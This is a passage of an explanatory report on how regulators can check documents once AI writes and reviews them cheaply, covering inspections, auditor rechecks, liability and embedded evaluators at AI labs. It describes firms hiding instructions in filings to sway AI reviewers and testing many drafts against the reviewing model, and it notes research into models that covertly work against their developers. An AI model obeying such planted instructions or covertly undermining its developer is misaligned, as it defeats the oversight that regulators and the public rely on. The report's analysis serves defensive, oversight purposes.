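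The human figure somewhat overstates how well people did, because the team had removed the hard cases. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement among the researchers was only 53 per cent. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how well each one fitted the question. A grant applicant could exploit that by closely following the wording of the call.

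AI reviewers do much better with explicit criteria for a good answer. In a study by RAND, a research institute, an AI grader with an explicit marking scheme performed at least as well as a small group of non-experts, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Gemini came close to legal experts when it judged invented files against articles of the EU's AI Act. But explicit criteria are also the easiest for an AI writer to satisfy.

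### When the writer and the reviewer think alike

Suppose a plant has ten serious hazards, and the AI model that drafts its safety case overlooks two of them. A reviewer who also misses a fifth of hazards, but independently of the model, would leave 0.4 undiscovered on average. If the regulator uses the same model as its reviewer, it may well overlook the same two hazards, and the review would then increase confidence in the safety case without finding either one.

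There is some evidence that similar tools find similar flaws. Stenberg noticed that curl now gets detailed duplicate reports, in which separate people describe the same flaw in much the same way because they ran the same tools. Such tools may also miss the same flaws. Using a model from another developer should help, but perhaps less than it appears to, since both models have learned from much of the same text. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, both failed to name the defeater that Bloomfield thought most important in an engineering report.

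Applicants will also learn to write for AI reviewers. Suppose a careless firm's plan has a 10 per cent chance of passing an AI review, and the firm can test drafts on the same model. If it generates 20 quite different versions, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one passes, and the firm then files only that one. A human reviewer would be harder to practise on, because the firm can't ask her to read 20 drafts in private.

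Hidden instructions are a cruder method that can also influence AI reviewers. Some conferences have put them in the papers they send out, to catch reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot. One conference caught hundreds of people this way in 2026, as The Transmitter reported in *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. A firm could likewise hide a sentence in its filing that asks for approval. An agency can strip out invisible text, but not ordinary sentences that happen to make its model more likely to approve the filing.

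### Checking a document against the facts

AI review is most useful when the model can compare a claim with something outside the document. In November 2026, Anthropic's automated scanner searched curl's source code and sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The team judged that five were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

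The scanner found a genuine problem in 41 of 45 cases, because it could read the code itself and often supply a way to reproduce the fault. It was much worse at judging which problems mattered, and many involved combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Having the scanner find problems and staff judge their importance is still a good division of labour if the overseer has enough staff.

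A chemical regulator could use AI in a similar way. A model could go through thousands of emergency plans and list every plant that claims to close its main valve faster than any comparable plant has managed in a drill. It could also find plans that give two different sizes for the same tank, or compare each plan with the plant's alarm log. If a plan says closing the valve takes ten minutes, but the log shows an alarm at 2.10 a.m. and a closed valve at 2.31, the plant needs to explain the difference. That comparison works only if the log is genuine, and a plant that supplies its own log could have AI write that too.

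## What can overseers check instead of the document?

Direct verification means checking the underlying facts by inspection, testing, interview or access to original data. For example, an inspector can stand in the chlorine plant's control room at night and time the crew herself rather than rely on the plan or the alarm log. This takes much more staff time than reading documents, but inspectors don't have to visit every firm, because the risk of a visit may be enough to deter a careless one.

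### How many firms would a regulator have to visit?

In the worked example of safety reports, once AI had made writing cheap, a careless firm could file a false report for 6 and gain an approval worth 50, leaving it 44 better off. A fine of 400 for false reports deters this firm only if the chance of being fined is above 11 per cent. Inspectors also miss some false reports, for example because they visit in the daytime and meet the better crew. If they recognise half of the false reports they check, the regulator has to inspect about 22 per cent of filings to deter the firm. If the regulator also withdraws the approval, the firm stands to lose 450, and inspecting 20 per cent is enough.

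The chlorine plant has to file in any case, so how likely a fine must be to deter cheating depends on how much the manager saves by skipping the work. If the tests behind an honest report would cost 52, the chance of a fine has to exceed 13 per cent, which means inspecting more than 26 per cent of filings.

For a regulator with 1,000 firms, 22 per cent is 220 visits. If one inspector can make 30 visits a year, that takes seven or eight inspectors, and a small regulator may have two. Their 60 visits would give a false report only a 3 per cent chance of a fine, so the fine would have to be almost 1,500 to deter false reports. But if a firm has only 300 to lose, a fine of 1,500 deters it no more than a fine of 300.

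Better inspections reduce the number needed. Inspectors who arrive unannounced at night and recognise nine false reports in ten would need about 122 visits instead of 220. Inspectors are also more likely to catch a false report if it stays on file for longer. If each report is valid for five years, two inspectors can reach 300 of the 1,000 firms in that time, and a careless firm faces a 15 per cent chance of a fine. At its 2025 rate, EPA could visit at most about a fifth of its chemical sites in the five years between filings, and only if it never visited the same site twice. But a plant that reported a false shutdown time may have a leak in the second year and not be inspected until the fourth.

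AI can help choose which firms to visit, but a regulator that relies on it too heavily will make too few visits to the firms it doesn't flag. If a model flags 200 of the 1,000 filings as odd, and inspectors spend 160 of their 300 visits on those firms, the other 800 face less than a 9 per cent chance of a fine. That is too low to deter them, and a careless firm can use AI to make its filing look ordinary. To deter the unflagged firms, the inspectors would have to keep 176 visits for them.

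Most of the firms that overseers visit will be honest. A visit also takes about as much of the manager's time at a firm of 20 people as at one of 2,000, so it burdens the small firm more.

### Rechecking auditors in Gujarat

A regulator with a small staff can cover more firms by having private auditors visit them and then checking the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

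Each highly polluting plant in Gujarat had to choose and pay an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. On average, plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that its review of them was mostly a formality.

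The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues chose about half of them at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days after the audit.
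- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29 per cent of the audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were only just below it, perhaps because much lower readings would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

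About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest falls at the dirtiest plants. These measurements came mostly from the same colleges, so the result does not depend on plants' own reports, whereas Bennear's study of American planning laws did. Plants also faced a real threat of punishment, without which honest reports would have given them little reason to clean up. Duflo and colleagues linked 8,627 inspections of the plants in their sample to 4,269 later actions by the regulator, which ranged from warning letters to orders cutting off the electricity.

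Duflo and colleagues tested all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, for example, and rechecks do less good if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win customers. The experiment lasted two years in one state, and other industries may respond differently.

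The new system cost about 21,000 rupees ($420) more per plant each year than the old one, not counting the rechecks. The researchers had raised the money themselves, so a permanent scheme would have to charge the plants or use public funds. The rechecks were economical because each auditor handled many plants. An auditor who invents readings at ten plants, each with a 20 per cent chance of a recheck, has about an 89 per cent chance of being rechecked at least once.

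A language model could write an audit report with believable readings that avoid the telltale cluster just below the limit, but it can't change what a college finds in the waste water ten days later. The plant can change that result by running its filters properly on a day when it expects visitors, which is a good reason to keep the rechecks unannounced.

### Random inspections in California

Inspections can also improve safety when nobody is comparing them with a report. The effect is usually hard to measure because officials tend to visit workplaces that have just had an accident or a complaint, where injuries would often fall afterwards anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem in California, where the workplace safety agency has to choose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and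 Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than uninspected ones. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival, though they could have missed small effects in a sample of this size.

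HealthDay's *Workplace Inspections Reduce Job Injuries and Related Costs* reports that the injury figures came from the workers' compensation system. They therefore count claims, and an inspection could change how readily workers file claims as well as how often they get hurt. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) notes that the sample included only single-plant firms, so a large company with many sites might respond differently.

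The study did not examine whether firms' paperwork became more accurate. It is relevant because an inspector who finds an unguarded machine can have it fixed, whatever the safety manual contains. A firm can fake little with AI during such a visit, but AI could affect which firms are visited. The federal Site-Specific Targeting programme chose workplaces with very high injury rates, typically two to four times the US average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. If a programme like this relies on records that employers keep, a firm can avoid being chosen by falsifying them. Choosing some workplaces at random, as California does, limits how much a firm gains from this.

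### Logs, interviews and drills

An inspector can go beyond reading a plan, without repeating every measurement, by asking for the original data. At the chlorine plant, she could copy the alarm log directly from the control system, which would give the manager less chance to hand over one written by AI. The security company that receives the plant's alarms is an even safer source, because the manager can't rewrite its record of when they sounded. The screenshot forms that Delve allegedly used would not have provided this protection.

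Once the connection exists, checking a log takes less time than visiting the site. But the regulator needs someone who understands the plant's software, and it has to protect a copy of data that competitors or criminals might want. A small plant with handwritten logs may have to buy new equipment before it can comply.

Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. An inspector might ask two night operators separately where the breathing apparatus is and which valve they would close first. Managers could use AI to generate likely questions and have operators rehearse the answers, although an operator who has rehearsed enough to answer unexpected questions about the valve has more or less learned the procedure. An hour-long interview requires few resources, but the burden falls on junior employees, who may have to choose between answering honestly and keeping their manager's goodwill.

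A live demonstration is harder to fake than a log, but a plant can stage one. If the plant has four night crews and only one can close the valve in ten minutes, a manager who chooses the crew will choose that one. An inspector who picks a night at random has a 75 per cent chance of seeing one of the slow crews. The drill interrupts work and requires the inspector to work at night, so it makes sense to reserve it for the few claims that the town's safety depends on.

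### Signatures and personal liability

Requiring a signature takes the regulator almost no effort, because the signer does the checking. Whether she checks properly depends on what the law holds her responsible for.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires the chief executive and finance chief of each listed company to certify its financial reports personally. An executive who certifies a report knowing it to be false risks up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the false certification is wilful. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals, was the first chief executive to face such charges. Five former finance chiefs of the company had pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud, but Scrushy blamed subordinates for hiding it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors have seldom used the charge since,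 which could mean that the law deters false certification or that it is too hard to prove what an executive knew. AI makes such knowledge harder to prove, since an executive can now say she trusted the software.

A duty to check is easier to enforce than a duty not to lie. Under federal Rule 11, an American lawyer who signs a court filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry. In *A Policy Is Not Evidence*, Kavalir (2026) describes how a court applied this rule to the Reaves Law Firm in Tennessee. The firm's opponents complained that one of its motions and two later filings contained invented quotations. The court ordered the firm to explain what it had done to verify its citations. The firm produced an internal email about mandatory AI ethics training, but nothing to show that the training had taken place, and pointed out that its general counsel had since left. The court sanctioned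 the firm anyway, noting that its namesake had signed the filings himself.

Nobody had to prove that the firm knew the quotations were false. But the case began only because the opponents looked them up, and a chemical plant has no opponent who reads its emergency plan. Kavalir recommends that firms record, at the time of review, who reviewed an AI's output and what they concluded. Kavalir founded an institute that promotes such practices, but the advice is sensible. AI could invent that record too, so an investigator would want to compare it with when the reviewer opened the files.

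Liability shifts the work of checking easily produced documents to whoever signs them. If AI lets a company file 200 statements a year instead of 20, and each takes two hours to check, the signer needs 400 hours a year instead of 40. If the company doesn't give her that time, she will sign statements she hasn't checked. The law should therefore name someone who can refuse to sign or demand more staff. At the chlorine plant, that is probably the director who sets the safety budget, not the safety manager.

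### METR inside Anthropic

AI companies are among the hardest organisations to inspect, because most of the relevant evidence is on their computers and much of it is secret. Several have promised to let outside assessors work inside the company, which they call embedded evaluation. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access.

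According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain categories, such as customer data and model architectures, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

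METR's first results show what a reader of Anthropic's public documents would have missed. In a public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded more reassuring than the evidence behind it.

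METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The weakness is that outsiders can't check METR. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from that report, not only the categories it described in October. Redaction had mattered less in an earlier METR exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

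In November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to trust METR's document instead of Anthropic's. That is still an improvement, since METR had seen the data and had less reason than Anthropic to play it down.

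The work took METR about fifteen interviews and the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a person-year on one question at one company. Governments could do this for the handful of companies that build the most capable models, but a regulator overseeing 1,000 chemical plants would need about 500 person-years to do the same at each plant.

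METR took no money from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data. If these were Anthropic's models, METR faced the same conflict of interest as a developer whose models help assess themselves.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot the company announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) collects many of their terms. Two of the four have published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

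| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, with possible redactions |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed |
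| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December; may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can report what OpenAI refused, and it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The restriction on unreleased models matters because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

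Apollo's terms limit what it can publish from interviews. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes. It also lets OpenAI block publication of a true statement about something the logs didn't record, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

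Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices and their investigations valuable, but that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Anthropic can revoke METR's access, a power banks don't have over their examiners.

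In the Gujarat experiment, plants could not choose their auditor, and someone else remeasured a fifth of the auditors' readings. METR and Transluce have given up payment from the companies they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but the companies still choose their assessors and no second team routinely repeats the work. A government could add both safeguards by assigning assessors itself and giving a second team the unredacted evidence under the same duty of secrecy.

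Even then, AI risk would be harder to check than waste water, where two chemists who sample the same outlet should get similar readings. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't yet make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' specific safety claims, which would at least give two teams the same thing to test.

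### What inspectors still need from the paperwork

Most of these checks require a document. The engineering colleges in Gujarat could identify a false reading only because an auditor had recorded it. METR could test Anthropic's statement about its research because the statement contained a number.

The document also has to exist before the inspector arrives. If the chlorine plant had filed nothing and the crew took 20 minutes to close the valve in a drill, the manager could say she had always planned for 20 minutes. If she has already filed a plan that allows ten minutes, the same drill shows that the plan is wrong, and the regulator can ask what she based it on.

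The document for these checks can be short and inexpensive. A one-line record of the valve drill is enough if it names the crew. AI could invent that line, but an inspector who doubts it can ask the people named whether they were there, and then have them close the valve.
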